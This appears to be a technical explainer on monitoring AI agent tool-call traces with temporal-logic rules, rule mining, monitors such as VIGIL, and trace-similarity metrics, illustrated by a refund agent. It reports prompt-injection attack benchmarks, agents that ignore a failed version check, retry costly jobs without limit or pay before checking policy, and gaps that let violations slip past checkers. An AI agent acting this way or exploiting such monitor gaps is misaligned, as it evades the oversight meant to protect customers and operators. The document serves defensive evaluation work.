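The "too weak" case is a realistic risk. MANTRA's sample formula for checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker has this form, so it would accept a trace in which the agent assigned one worker, checked the inventory and then assigned another.

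A disagreement doesn't show which description is wrong, so a language model looks at the trace and proposes a correction to the world model or the checks. Z3 then compares them again. This repeats for at most five rounds, and any remaining disagreements go to a person.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases with GPT 5.4 and kept 285, or 41%. They kept 71% for the τ²-bench airline policy but only 26% for a cabin-safety manual with more than 16,000 words and 148 tools. They didn't review the unresolved cases, so some of the rejected ones may have been correct. They inspected the cases that passed and removed 12, some because a check required an exact string as an argument.

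The same language model writes both descriptions, so it could misread a sentence the same way twice, and Z3 would not detect the error. The researchers saw no such case in their inspection. Even a correct set of checks applies only to its own task because it contains that task's values, so a team would still need general rules for runs outside the test suite.

### Mining rules from past runs

A team without a usable policy document can mine rules from recorded runs, or traces, if it has enough of them. A mining program fills patterns such as precedence and response with every combination of tools and keeps the candidate rules that fit the traces well. Two common measures of fit are support and confidence. Their definitions vary, but in a simple version that counts traces, support is the share of all traces in which the rule's condition occurs and the rule holds. Confidence is the share of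 traces with that condition in which the rule holds.

Suppose a team has these five runs of the refund agent, all of which it considers good:

1. `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`
2. `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`
3. `get_order`, `search_kb`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`
4. `get_order`, `check_policy`, `email` (the customer asked too late)
5. `get_order`, `email` (the customer asked where a parcel was)

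| Candidate rule | Traces with the condition | Traces where it also holds | Support | Confidence | In the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund comes only after a policy check. | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% | yes |
| An email follows every refund. | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% | yes |
| A refund follows every policy check. | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% | no |
| A policy check comes only after an order lookup. | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% | no |
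| No second order lookup follows the first. | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | no |

The last rule has the best scores, although nobody required it. It would fail run C, where the agent harmlessly looks up the order twice. Counting the condition prevents vacuous satisfaction from inflating the scores, but it can't distinguish a requirement from a habit. The agent behaved this way in every recorded run, perhaps only because of its old model or prompt. If the team then changes the model and the agent drops the habit, the mined rule raises a false alarm.

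Prohibitions are even harder to mine. The policy forbids `delete_record` but not, say, `ask_supervisor`. The five runs contain no calls to either tool, so they provide the same evidence against both.

Errors in the recordings cause the opposite problem. Suppose the collection also includes a sixth run, `get_order`, `refund`, `email`. The rule that a refund needs a policy check now has a confidence of 75%, the same as the mistaken rule that every check leads to a refund, so no confidence threshold can keep one and discard the other. A team that selects recordings by outcome can easily include such runs by accident, because a near miss leaves the database in the correct state.

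*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two problems in logs of business processes, which can lack behaviour that the process allows and contain behaviour that deviates from it. In the paper's sample log of insurance claims, three cases end in a cancellation, but only two record the claim's creation first. The third could be an error, or the record of the claim's creation could be missing. The system therefore adds knowledge from outside the log. An expert describes the process in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into Declare rules and asks about unclear points. The expert can review the rules and choose the plausible ones. For an agent, it is best to ask the policy's owner whether each mined rule is correct.

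### Testing a rule before use

A rule from any source needs testing, first for compatibility with the other rules. A solver checks this by looking for at least one trace that satisfies the whole set. However, rules can pass this test merely because the trace avoids the situation in which they conflict. For example, a privacy rule that forbids all emails, `G ¬email`, is compatible with a rule that an email must follow every refund, but only in runs without a refund. Adding `F refund`, which requires a refund to occur, exposes the conflict because no run can satisfy all three formulas. It makes sense to repeat the query for each important task that the agent must be able to complete.

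A rule should also accept a run known to be correct and reject one known to be wrong. R is a good choice for the correct run, and it catches `(G ¬refund) U check_policy`, which would pass a solver's satisfiability check. For the response rule, R without its final email is the obvious run to reject, and it catches the formula with the missing "always". Adding a correct run without a refund also catches precedence rules that use "until" where "weak until" is needed.

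Mutated traces extend this idea. A program takes R and makes one small change at a time, by deleting, repeating, swapping or altering calls. Someone who knows the policy marks each result as acceptable or not, and the developer compares these marks with the verdicts of the rules. With the three original rules over tool names, the comparison looks like this:

| Change to R | Acceptable? | Verdict of the rules |
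|---|---|---|
| Delete `check_policy` (run A) | no | fail |
| Swap `check_policy` and `refund` (run B) | no | fail |
| Delete `email` | no | fail |
| Repeat `get_order` | yes | pass |
| Check order 119 instead of 118 | no | **pass** |
| Refund 118 dollars instead of 40 (run D) | no | **pass** |
| Repeat `refund` | no | **pass** |

The three bold verdicts mark gaps. To close the first two, the rules need access to the calls' arguments. The third gap is in the policy itself, which doesn't limit the agent to one payment. A rule mined from the agent's usual behavior in past runs would reject the acceptable change.

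### Keeping rules and reference traces up to date

A team can use reference traces instead of formulas. Someone has to approve each trace, but that person needs to know only the policy. This is an advantage because even specialists often write wrong formulas.

Reference traces take more work later, when the policy changes. Suppose a test suite has 60 reference traces, 40 of which contain a refund, and the company introduces a fraud check before every refund. Those 40 traces now show a workflow the company no longer accepts, so someone has to edit or re-record them. A team that uses rules adds one formula, `¬refund W fraud_check`, and leaves its existing formulas unchanged. Similarly, once MENTOR has translated a manual into rules, those rules apply to every task the manual covers.

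Changes to the tools affect both methods, but rules can fail silently. If the developers rename `refund` to `issue_refund` and forget to update the event mapping, the proposition `refund` is never true. The precedence and response rules then pass every run, including those that issue a refund without checking the policy. A comparison with a reference trace would show the unfamiliar name. An existence rule such as `F refund` in at least one test case also guards against this silent failure. If the developers instead rename `check_policy` without updating the mapping, the precedence rule fails every run with a refund.

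When the policy changes, a team has to find the rules that depend on the old wording. ShieldAgent stores the source passage with each policy, which helps with this and is worth doing even for rules that people write by hand. A reference trace has no such link, because it records what the agent did but not which steps the policy required.

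## How accurately rule checkers judge recorded agent runs

Rules that pass all their author's tests can still do badly on real logs, where approvals may be missing and a tool's name may not match what it does. To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers apply it to recorded runs already labeled good or bad. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of bad runs that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.

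### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules meant to suit any agent. Each requires an approval before a risky kind of call: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. For destructive calls the rule is

`G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`

The logs came from three published benchmarks, and no new agents were run. AgentDojo contains ordinary runs and prompt-injection attacks, and labels whether each attack succeeded. STAC has 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually, with the harmful step at the end. R-Judge has 571 records labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo runs in the table come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

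| Recorded runs | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The errors seem to come from the rules, the event mapping or the log rather than from the monitoring software. On the STAC log, four monitors flagged exactly the same 347 attacks: an unmodified copy of MonPoly, its formally verified version, the independently developed DejaVu and the researchers' own checker.

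The main problem is that the AgentDojo logs contain no approval events, so `O approved(a)` is false at every position. In these logs, the rule is therefore equivalent to `G ¬destructive`, which holds only if the agent never makes a destructive call. The other four rules simplify in the same way, so together the five rules just forbid certain kinds of tool. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would give the same verdicts.

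Such a list works badly when the agent's job requires the risky action. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the benign runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or exports, they flagged only 16.5% of the attacks and 11.1% of the benign runs.

Even the 97.4% detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because a run counts as detected if any rule fires anywhere in it, and an attacked run contains the user's own task as well as the attacker's. A checker that flagged the user's rent payment but missed the theft would still be counted as detecting the attack. Four in five ordinary banking runs set off a rule, so legitimate calls probably account for some of the detections.

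The misses have other causes. In STAC, 136 attacks ended with a kind of action that none of the five rules covers, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. In R-Judge, the harm is usually in the text, such as bad advice or leaked private information, and the order of the calls doesn't reveal it.

These rates also vary with the agent. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo publishes, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the generic rules to select runs for human review rather than to block calls. That seems right, although a team whose agent constantly transfers money would have to review most of its runs.

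### What more information in the log buys

The payee rule, which accepts a transfer only if the recipient appears in earlier account data, needs no approval events. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the generic money rule on its own. For office tasks, they also tested a similar rule that allows emails only to people who appear in the directory fields of earlier tool results.

| Tasks and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
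|---|---|---|
| Banking: approval before any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: approval before sending anything | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: known recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the payee rule had a false-alarm rate 20 percentage points lower than the generic rule's and a detection rate about nine points lower. Its flags were more informative, because an attacked run was 2.9 times as likely as a benign run to be flagged, compared with 1.8 times under the generic rule.

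The payee rule probably reduces false alarms less for most models than the table suggests. The table's banking figures come from only 25 benign runs, of which the generic rule flagged 11 and the payee rule 6, a reduction of 20 percentage points. The median reduction across the 22 models was 8 points. In a pooled set of 700 benign banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the generic rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but it is less useful than the size of the reduction, because the payee rule can fire only where the generic rule also fires and so could not have flagged any additional runs.

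A rule that relies on earlier data is only as trustworthy as that data. An attacker who can write text into the trace may be able to forge the history the rule depends on.

These logs have no timestamps and almost no approvals, so more detailed rules could not be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues could recover a recipient in only 38.8% of the AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of the STAC attacks and 5.8% of the R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks records the state before and after a call in a structured form, or marks which actions are irreversible.

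Searching more broadly for approvals doesn't help much. Tool names alone show an approval in 6 of the 483 STAC attacks. A search of the users' messages for wording that grants permission finds it in 39. But permission could justify the harmful step only if it came before that step, and it did so in only three attacks.

The twelve-field log format that Kekatos and colleagues propose would close only some of these gaps. It has no field that marks irreversible actions, and its approval field stays empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything. For the refund agent, an approval identifier could link a supervisor's permission to a particular refund, and the fields for the state before and after a call could confirm that the money left the account. Unlike researchers who reuse old logs, a company that tests its own agent can add the fields and a turn for approving refunds before it records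 any runs.

### Errors in the event mapping

Kekatos and colleagues assign tools to risk classes by searching for strings in their names. For example, a tool with `transfer` in its name is classed as moving money, and one with `delete` is classed as destructive. This method is quick to set up, but it gives no warning when it fails.

The string `ack` caused Slack invitations to be classified as approvals, which affected 595 calls. Fixing this raised the detection rate for attacks in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. In the money class, the string `transaction` also wrongly matched `get_most_recent_transactions`, a harmless lookup. Correcting both errors raised the overall detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

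A borrowed mapping can easily go wrong, as with the refund agent. The published list would correctly classify `delete_record` as destructive. It would not match `refund`, because its money words include `payment` and `transfer` but not `refund`, or `email`, because it contains `send_email` instead. The agent could therefore pay out any amount without triggering the money rule.

To measure such errors, the researchers labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at how the labels would affect the results. The keyword mapping put 47 of them (87%) in the right class. They then repeated the main tests with different mappings:

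| Mapping | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo benign runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, corrected with the hand labels | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that fit several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The corrected mapping is more accurate, but it increases the false-alarm rate by half and can't make up for missing approvals. The increase is expected when rules have been reduced to a list of forbidden tools, because recognising more risky tools also means flagging more runs that use them legitimately.

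### Task-specific rules, single-call checks and a model judge

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL with task-specific rules. They collected 152 runs of agents using "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation may require, for instance, that the agent validate an archive before deleting the original files. They inspected the runs by hand and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as benign. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the written requirements into rules, and the solver checked whether each trace satisfied them.

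VIGIL was compared with three other checkers. AgentSpec evaluates its rules when the agent proposes a particular action. Progent turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. The third was Claude Opus 4.6, used here as a judge that read the whole trace and the documentation and decided directly whether there was a violation.

| Checker | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
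|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |

AgentSpec and Progent missed around half of the violations, partly because of how Li and colleagues set up the comparison. Where a policy depended on earlier events, they gave both systems the closest approximation based only on the current call. The result shows how much a checker loses without the history, but it doesn't fairly measure the best that a determined user could get out of AgentSpec. Progent also raised many false alarms because it rejects any call that isn't on its list of permitted calls, and the policies rarely named every safe command.

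The judge and the rule checker used the same language model. The model found 48 violations when it judged the traces itself, and 69 when it only wrote the rules and a solver checked the traces against them. It seems to be harder for the model to notice that a required step is missing from a long trace than to write down that the step is required. The judge raised five false alarms and the rule checker raised eight, but that difference is too small to mean much.

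VIGIL's advantage almost disappears when a single call reveals the violation. On 629 AgentDojo cases, VIGIL found 298 violations, the judge 297 and AgentSpec 290. On SafeAgentBench, which tests agents that plan physical tasks, VIGIL found 234 and AgentSpec 231. A team whose policy mainly forbids certain commands would gain little from VIGIL, the more elaborate system.

The AgentDojo result isn't comparable to the much lower 70.1% that Kekatos and colleagues reported, although both studies used runs from the same version of GPT-4o. Li and colleagues scored a smaller set of cases under their own protocol, while Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to 6,803 runs.

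The way the 152 runs were selected probably made them easier for VIGIL to judge. The researchers kept a violation only if they could identify the broken requirement and the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded ambiguous cases. The recall of 95.8% therefore applies to violations that a careful person can find in the trace. Some of the benign runs had no checkable requirement, which gave VIGIL fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The sample is also small, so eight false alarms in 80 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 19%.

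Precision depends on how common violations are, and almost half of the runs in this test contained one. If a company checked 1,000 runs and 50 contained a violation, VIGIL would, at the same rates, catch about 48 of the 50 and also flag 95 of the 950 good runs. Only about one in three of its alarms would be real. People could still inspect all the alarms from a regression suite of a few hundred runs, but probably not those from an agent that handles thousands of customers a day.

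### Where VIGIL's errors come from

VIGIL misses violations when the important steps happen inside a script, as with the unencrypted archive. Its false alarms tend to come from errors in translating policies into rules. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule left out "bulk" and flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. Similarly, the policy "Ask a supervisor before refunding several orders at once" could become a rule that the agent must ask a supervisor before every refund, and a correct agent would then fail most of its tests.

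VIGIL also retranslates the policy for each trace, using the tools and arguments in that trace. The model could therefore produce slightly different rules for two runs of the same test. In regression testing, this would make it hard to tell whether the agent or the rules had changed. Saving one reviewed set of rules avoids the problem.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Without the step that maps the arguments of commands and scripts to named fields, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% and the false-alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 16.2%. VIGIL could still identify which tools the agent had called, but often not which file or object a call concerned. Removing the structured format that guides the translation reduced recall less, to 90.3%. A team with limited time should probably improve how it maps events to fields before it works on the wording of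 its rules.

The researchers also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34, or 77%. They don't report how many violations the other runs contained, so the test doesn't measure recall.

One of the confirmed cases is a typical precedence violation. A Databricks skill instructs the agent to stop if the command-line program is older than version 0.292.0. The agent checked the version, got a result that didn't meet the requirement, and carried on with the deployment. A rule that required only that the agent check the version would have accepted this run. The rule has to require that the check passed, just as a refund rule has to require that `check_policy` allowed the refund.

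In another case, the skill itself was flawed. NVIDIA's instructions for running evaluations set no limit on retries, and an agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A checker that only enforces the written policy can't find gaps in that policy, so Li and colleagues also gave VIGIL general rules that apply across skills.

### Scoring how closely a run followed the procedure

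A yes-or-no verdict treats an agent that got one argument wrong like an agent that ignored the whole procedure. Elkoussy and Perez instead give each trace a compliance score between 0 and 1. Every rule has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A program generates the rules from a reference trace and sorts them into six layers. The last column of the table shows possible rules for the refund agent, assuming it also has a `deny_refund` tool.

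| Layer | What it checks | Weight per rule | Example for order 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right branch | 2 | `refund` occurs and `deny_refund` doesn't |
| 2 | Arguments given in the request | 1.5 | `get_order` receives 118 |
| 3 | Order of the whole sequence | 4 | The four calls occur in the same order as in R |
| 4 | Order of two calls | 3 | `check_policy` comes before `refund` |
| 5 | Number of calls | 3 | `refund` occurs exactly once |
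| 6 | Exact arguments, including computed values | 1 | `refund` receives order 118 and 40 dollars |

With one rule in each layer, the total weight is 14.5. Run B, which pays before it checks the policy, violates the rules in layers 3 and 4. Its score is 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52. Run D violates only the rule in layer 6, so it scores 1 − 1/14.5, or about 0.93, despite paying the customer nearly three times too much.

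Elkoussy and Perez have a good reason to give layer 6 a low weight. In their tasks, one early arithmetic error changes the arguments of many later calls, so equal weights would drag down the score of an agent that otherwise followed the procedure. A refund desk would need different weights, since a wrong amount is among its worst possible mistakes. A team can also avoid choosing weights by looking at the individual verdicts, which the system reports alongside the score. If a requirement must never fail, a single violation should fail the test whatever the total score is.

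### Seven models, and the trouble with ordering

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of task at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so the models couldn't guess the procedure from them. The correct traces contained 2 to 50 calls. The next table shows the share of rules the models satisfied in three of the layers, their average compliance score, and the share of runs with the right answer.

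| Model | Whole sequence | Order of two calls | Number of calls | Compliance score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 76.2% | 98.3% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 94.3% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
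| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 11.1% | 14.4% | 87.2% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 24.9% | 86.4% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Whole-sequence order was the weakest of the six layers for every model. Most models chose the right tools and called them the right number of times, but not in the prescribed order. The compliance score does not show how large this difference is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 but satisfied fewer than one in six of the sequence rules.

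It's less clear how many of these violations matter. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of them to shortcuts such as parallel calls, but they don't report how often the agents took these shortcuts. The effect of parallel calls also depends on how the checker orders them. The paper's formal definition gives every call its own position, but its discussion of the results refers to ordering by step.

Suppose that calls in the same step share a position, and the procedure applies `tool_b` to three numbers in turn. An agent that sends all three calls in one step violates the sequence rule, which requires them at three successive positions. The results are the same either way, because no call depends on another's result. This could partly explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro committed so many ordering violations yet gave so many right answers.

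The refund agent can also safely look up orders 118 and 119 in parallel, but it can't safely request `check_policy` and `refund` in parallel. A rule generator that copies the order of a reference trace can't distinguish the two cases. Someone has to mark which calls depend on earlier results, or keep only the ordering rules that the policy requires.

When the rules were enforced, a higher compliance score didn't reliably mean more right answers. In another version of the experiment, AgentLTL blocked calls that violated a rule and warned the model, but let a call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. The compliance score rose for five of the seven models. The share of right answers rose by two percentage points on average, but only two models improved. Gemma-4-31B rose from 50.8% to 91.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 55.6% to 78.6%. The other five did worse, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro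 fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. Models may handle blocked calls badly, or the rules may have forced them to abandon approaches that worked.

### Checking that answers rest on tool results

Elkoussy and Perez's repository experiment covered three models and 16 Python projects. The agents could list directories and read files, and they answered questions about where certain functions and classes were defined. Every name in an answer had to appear in a file that the agent had read.

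Refusals pass this rule vacuously. When the researchers instructed the models to answer only from what they had read, refusals made up 91.7% of the passes for Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 16.0% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. However, around half of all Qwen3.5-9B's answers passed the rule and were wrong. Typically, the model opened a plausible file and named it as the function's location, although the function was somewhere else. Such answers pass because the rule checks only that the agent saw a name, not that its claim about the name is true.

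The rule also rejects many correct answers. With the ordinary instructions, it rejected every answer from Qwen3.5-397B, although about half of them were right. Elkoussy and Perez think that the large models often answered from memory, in which case the rejections were correct. The rule also doesn't count a path that the agent saw in a directory listing unless the agent opened the file, and it rejects a long answer if a single name is unmatched.

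The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether the traces supported the answers. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of the runs, slightly more than the 75% or so expected by chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and two checkers that accepted answers at random at these rates would both accept 1.3% of them and both reject 74.0%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. The judge may be wrong as well, so the low agreement doesn't show which of the two is more accurate.

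A developer can fix the problem with refusals by adding an existence rule. For the question about a function's location, the rule would require the answer to name at least one file, and the test report would count refusals separately. The refund agent also needs an existence rule, because an email that mentions no amount satisfies the rule that every amount in the email must appear in a tool result. The test for order 118 should therefore also require the email to mention 40 dollars.

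## Measures of similarity between traces

A developer who has one good run of an agent can test later versions without writing any rules, by measuring how similar each new run is to the good one. The measures differ in what they ignore. The strictest treat every difference as a failure, while the loosest reduce a run to a few numbers and can give two runs the same score even if they leave a customer with different amounts of money.

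### Match modes

The `agentevals` package from LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, compares a candidate trace with a reference trace in one of four modes. *Evaluation Criteria* for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) defines three modes, and Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines the same three.

| Condition for a match | Name in `agentevals` | Name in Google's tools |
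|---|---|---|
| The same calls in the same order, and no others | strict | exact |
| All reference calls in the same order, extra calls allowed | – | in-order |
| The same calls in any order, and no others | unordered | – |
| All reference calls in any order, extra calls allowed | superset | any-order |
| No calls except those in the reference | subset | – |

Despite their similar names, LangChain's unordered mode rejects extra tool calls, while Google's any-order mode allows them. If a team moved its tests from LangChain's mode to Google's, an added `delete_record` call would no longer make a test fail.

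By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool and the same arguments. An agent that rewords its refund email therefore fails the check, although the customer gets the same information. Developers can change how LangChain compares arguments, for instance to require the exact refund amount but accept any wording in the email.

LangChain recommends strict mode when a policy lookup must come before an authorisation. Strict mode catches the wrong order, but it also fails an agent that makes one harmless extra lookup. Google's in-order mode allows the extra lookup, so it suits this purpose better, although it also has a gap.

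The gap is easier to see with the mode written as a formula. For the tool names in R, three of the modes correspond to these LTLf rules:

- In-order: `F(get_order ∧ X F(check_policy ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F email)))`
- Superset or any-order: `F get_order ∧ F check_policy ∧ F refund ∧ F email`
- Subset: `G(get_order ∨ check_policy ∨ refund ∨ email)`

The in-order formula requires the four calls to occur in sequence somewhere in the trace, but it doesn't limit what else happens. The run `get_order`, `refund`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email` matches, although the agent issued a refund before checking the policy and another afterward. The subset formula holds for an agent that makes no calls. It also holds when the agent makes a second identical refund, so developers should find out how their library counts repeated calls before relying on this mode.

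ADK applies the chosen mode to each user message separately, gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and averages the results over the conversation. If an agent handles four of five messages correctly but pays the wrong amount after the fifth, the conversation scores 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.8. It would fail at a threshold of 1.0.

### Precision and recall over calls

A match mode gives the same failing result to a run with one missing call and a run with nothing right. Google Cloud also offers two scores between 0 and 1:

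precision = (candidate calls that also occur in the reference) / (all candidate calls)

recall = (reference calls that also occur in the candidate) / (all reference calls)

Run A, which skips the policy check, has a precision of 3/3 = 1 and a recall of 3/4 = 0.75. The recall shows that a quarter of the reference is missing, but not which quarter. A run that skipped the email instead would get the same two scores.

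The scores also depend on what counts as the same call. In an example from Google Cloud's sample data, a home assistant should look up one user's preferences and then set the living room to 23 degrees. It looks up a different user's preferences instead, but sets the right temperature. Precision and recall are both 0.5 if the comparison includes arguments, and both 1 if it covers only tool names.

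Neither score depends on order, so B gets 1 on both when the agent pays before checking. Repeated calls cause a less obvious problem. If the agent makes the correct refund twice, all five of its calls occur in the reference and all four reference calls occur in its trace, so this run also gets 1 on both. A stricter count would let each reference call match only one candidate call, which would lower the precision to 4/5.

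Google Cloud's simplest score, for single tool use, is 1 if the trace contains a call to a chosen tool and 0 if it doesn't. For the refund tool, the score is 1 exactly when the trace satisfies the existence rule `F refund`.

### Edit distance

Edit distance accounts for order without requiring an exact match. It is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. In the most common version, the Levenshtein distance, each change has a weight of 1.

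Let x₁ … xₘ be the tool names in the reference and y₁ … yₙ those in the candidate. D(i, j) is the distance between the first i calls of the reference and the first j calls of the candidate. If one of the two sequences is empty, the only option is to insert or delete every call of the other:

D(i, 0) = i  and  D(0, j) = j

Every other value is the smallest of three options:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes xᵢ
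- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts yⱼ
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + s, where s is 0 if xᵢ and yⱼ are the same tool and 1 if they differ

A program fills in a table of these values row by row. The next table compares R, in the rows, with A, in the columns:

| | (empty) | `get_order` | `refund` | `email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `get_order` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `check_policy` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
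| `refund` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `email` | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** |

In the cell where the two refunds meet, deleting gives 1 + 1 = 2, inserting gives 2 + 1 = 3, and matching the refunds gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the value is the minimum, 1. The bottom right cell contains the distance between the whole traces, which is also 1.

To find the edits, the program follows its choices back from that cell. The emails match, the refunds match, a step up deletes `check_policy`, and the order lookups match. A test report can therefore name the missing call, which makes edit distance more useful than recall for finding out what went wrong. Filling the table takes about m × n steps, which is trivial for traces of a few dozen calls.

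Edit similarity turns the distance into a score:

edit similarity = 1 − D(m, n) / max(m, n)

Dividing by the length of the longer trace keeps the score between 0 and 1, because turning one trace into the other never takes more edits than the longer trace has steps. R and A have a similarity of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the same formula to compare repeated runs of one agent, averaging the score over every pair of runs.

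With this normalisation, the same mistake lowers the similarity less in a longer run. Skipping the policy check lowers the similarity to 0.75 when the reference has four calls but only to 0.98 when it has fifty. An agent that investigates a complaint thoroughly and then pays without a check therefore gets a better score than one that pays without a check right away.

Variants of edit distance differ in which edits they allow. Levenshtein distance doesn't allow swapping adjacent calls, so turning R into B takes two edits and gives a similarity of 0.5. Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts such a swap as one edit, which raises the similarity to 0.75. Counting a swap as one edit makes sense for typing errors, but not for a refund agent, where the swapped calls may be a payment and the check that should precede it.

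Other variants allow only insertions and deletions. The distance then depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of calls that occurs in both traces in the same order, possibly with other calls in between:

distance = m + n − 2 × LCS

For R and A, the longest common subsequence has three calls, so the distance is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. A run matches the reference in in-order mode if and only if their longest common subsequence is the whole reference.

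### Differences in arguments

The edit distance between R and D is 0 if only tool names are compared. If the arguments must also be identical, D's wrong amount counts as a full substitution, as if the agent had called a different tool.

Elkoussy and Perez use a compromise in AgentLTL. Changing only a call's arguments adds 0.5 to the distance, while changing the tool, inserting a call or deleting one adds 1. The distance between R and D is then 0.5. However, rewording an email also adds 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a payment of 118 dollars instead of 40. A refund desk would need a separate weight for each argument.

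Elkoussy and Perez turn the distance d into a score with exp(−d), which gives 0.61 for D and 0.37 for A. Unlike edit similarity, this score doesn't depend on the trace's length, so one skipped check has the same effect in a run of four calls as in a run of fifty. But ten missing calls reduce the score to less than 0.0001, so it is a poor way to compare long runs with several differences.

In a training experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the score made up a quarter of the reward, the compliance score made up half, and a correct answer earned the rest. The reference traces had only three to seven calls, so the exponential rarely applied to long lists of differences. Training raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on patterns the model had not seen, but these overall gains don't show how much the distance contributed.

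The Jaccard overlap gives partial credit for arguments that agree. For two sets P and Q, it is the number of elements they share divided by the number of elements in either:

J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

Yagubyan treats each argument's name and value as one element. R's refund has the set {order = 118, amount = 40} and D's has {order = 118, amount = 118}. The sets share one of three distinct elements, so their overlap is 1/3. The other three calls are identical, so each has an overlap of 1, and the average over the trace is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) / 4, or about 0.83.

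Yagubyan compares calls by their position in each trace, which works badly when a call is missing. A's refund is compared with R's policy check, and A's email with R's refund. Two of the three comparisons therefore involve different tools, even though every call in A has the right arguments. It would be better to compare the calls that the edit distance has matched.

According to Yagubyan, two calls to different tools always have an overlap of 0. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because `check_policy` for order 118 and `refund` for order 118 share the order number, which gives an overlap of 1/2. A program has to compare the tool names first and set the overlap to 0 if they differ.

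### Graphs and behavioural features

A sequence of tool calls shows their order but not which calls used the results of others. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies with a graph. The paper looks for signs of distillation, the training of one model on another's output, in how agents use tools.

Each tool call is a node in the graph. A sequential edge connects two consecutive calls, and a dependency edge connects two calls if the second uses a value from the first one's result. Since the same string can occur in two calls by coincidence, a language model decides whether the value came from the earlier result. Consecutive calls that have a dependency edge don't also get a sequential one.

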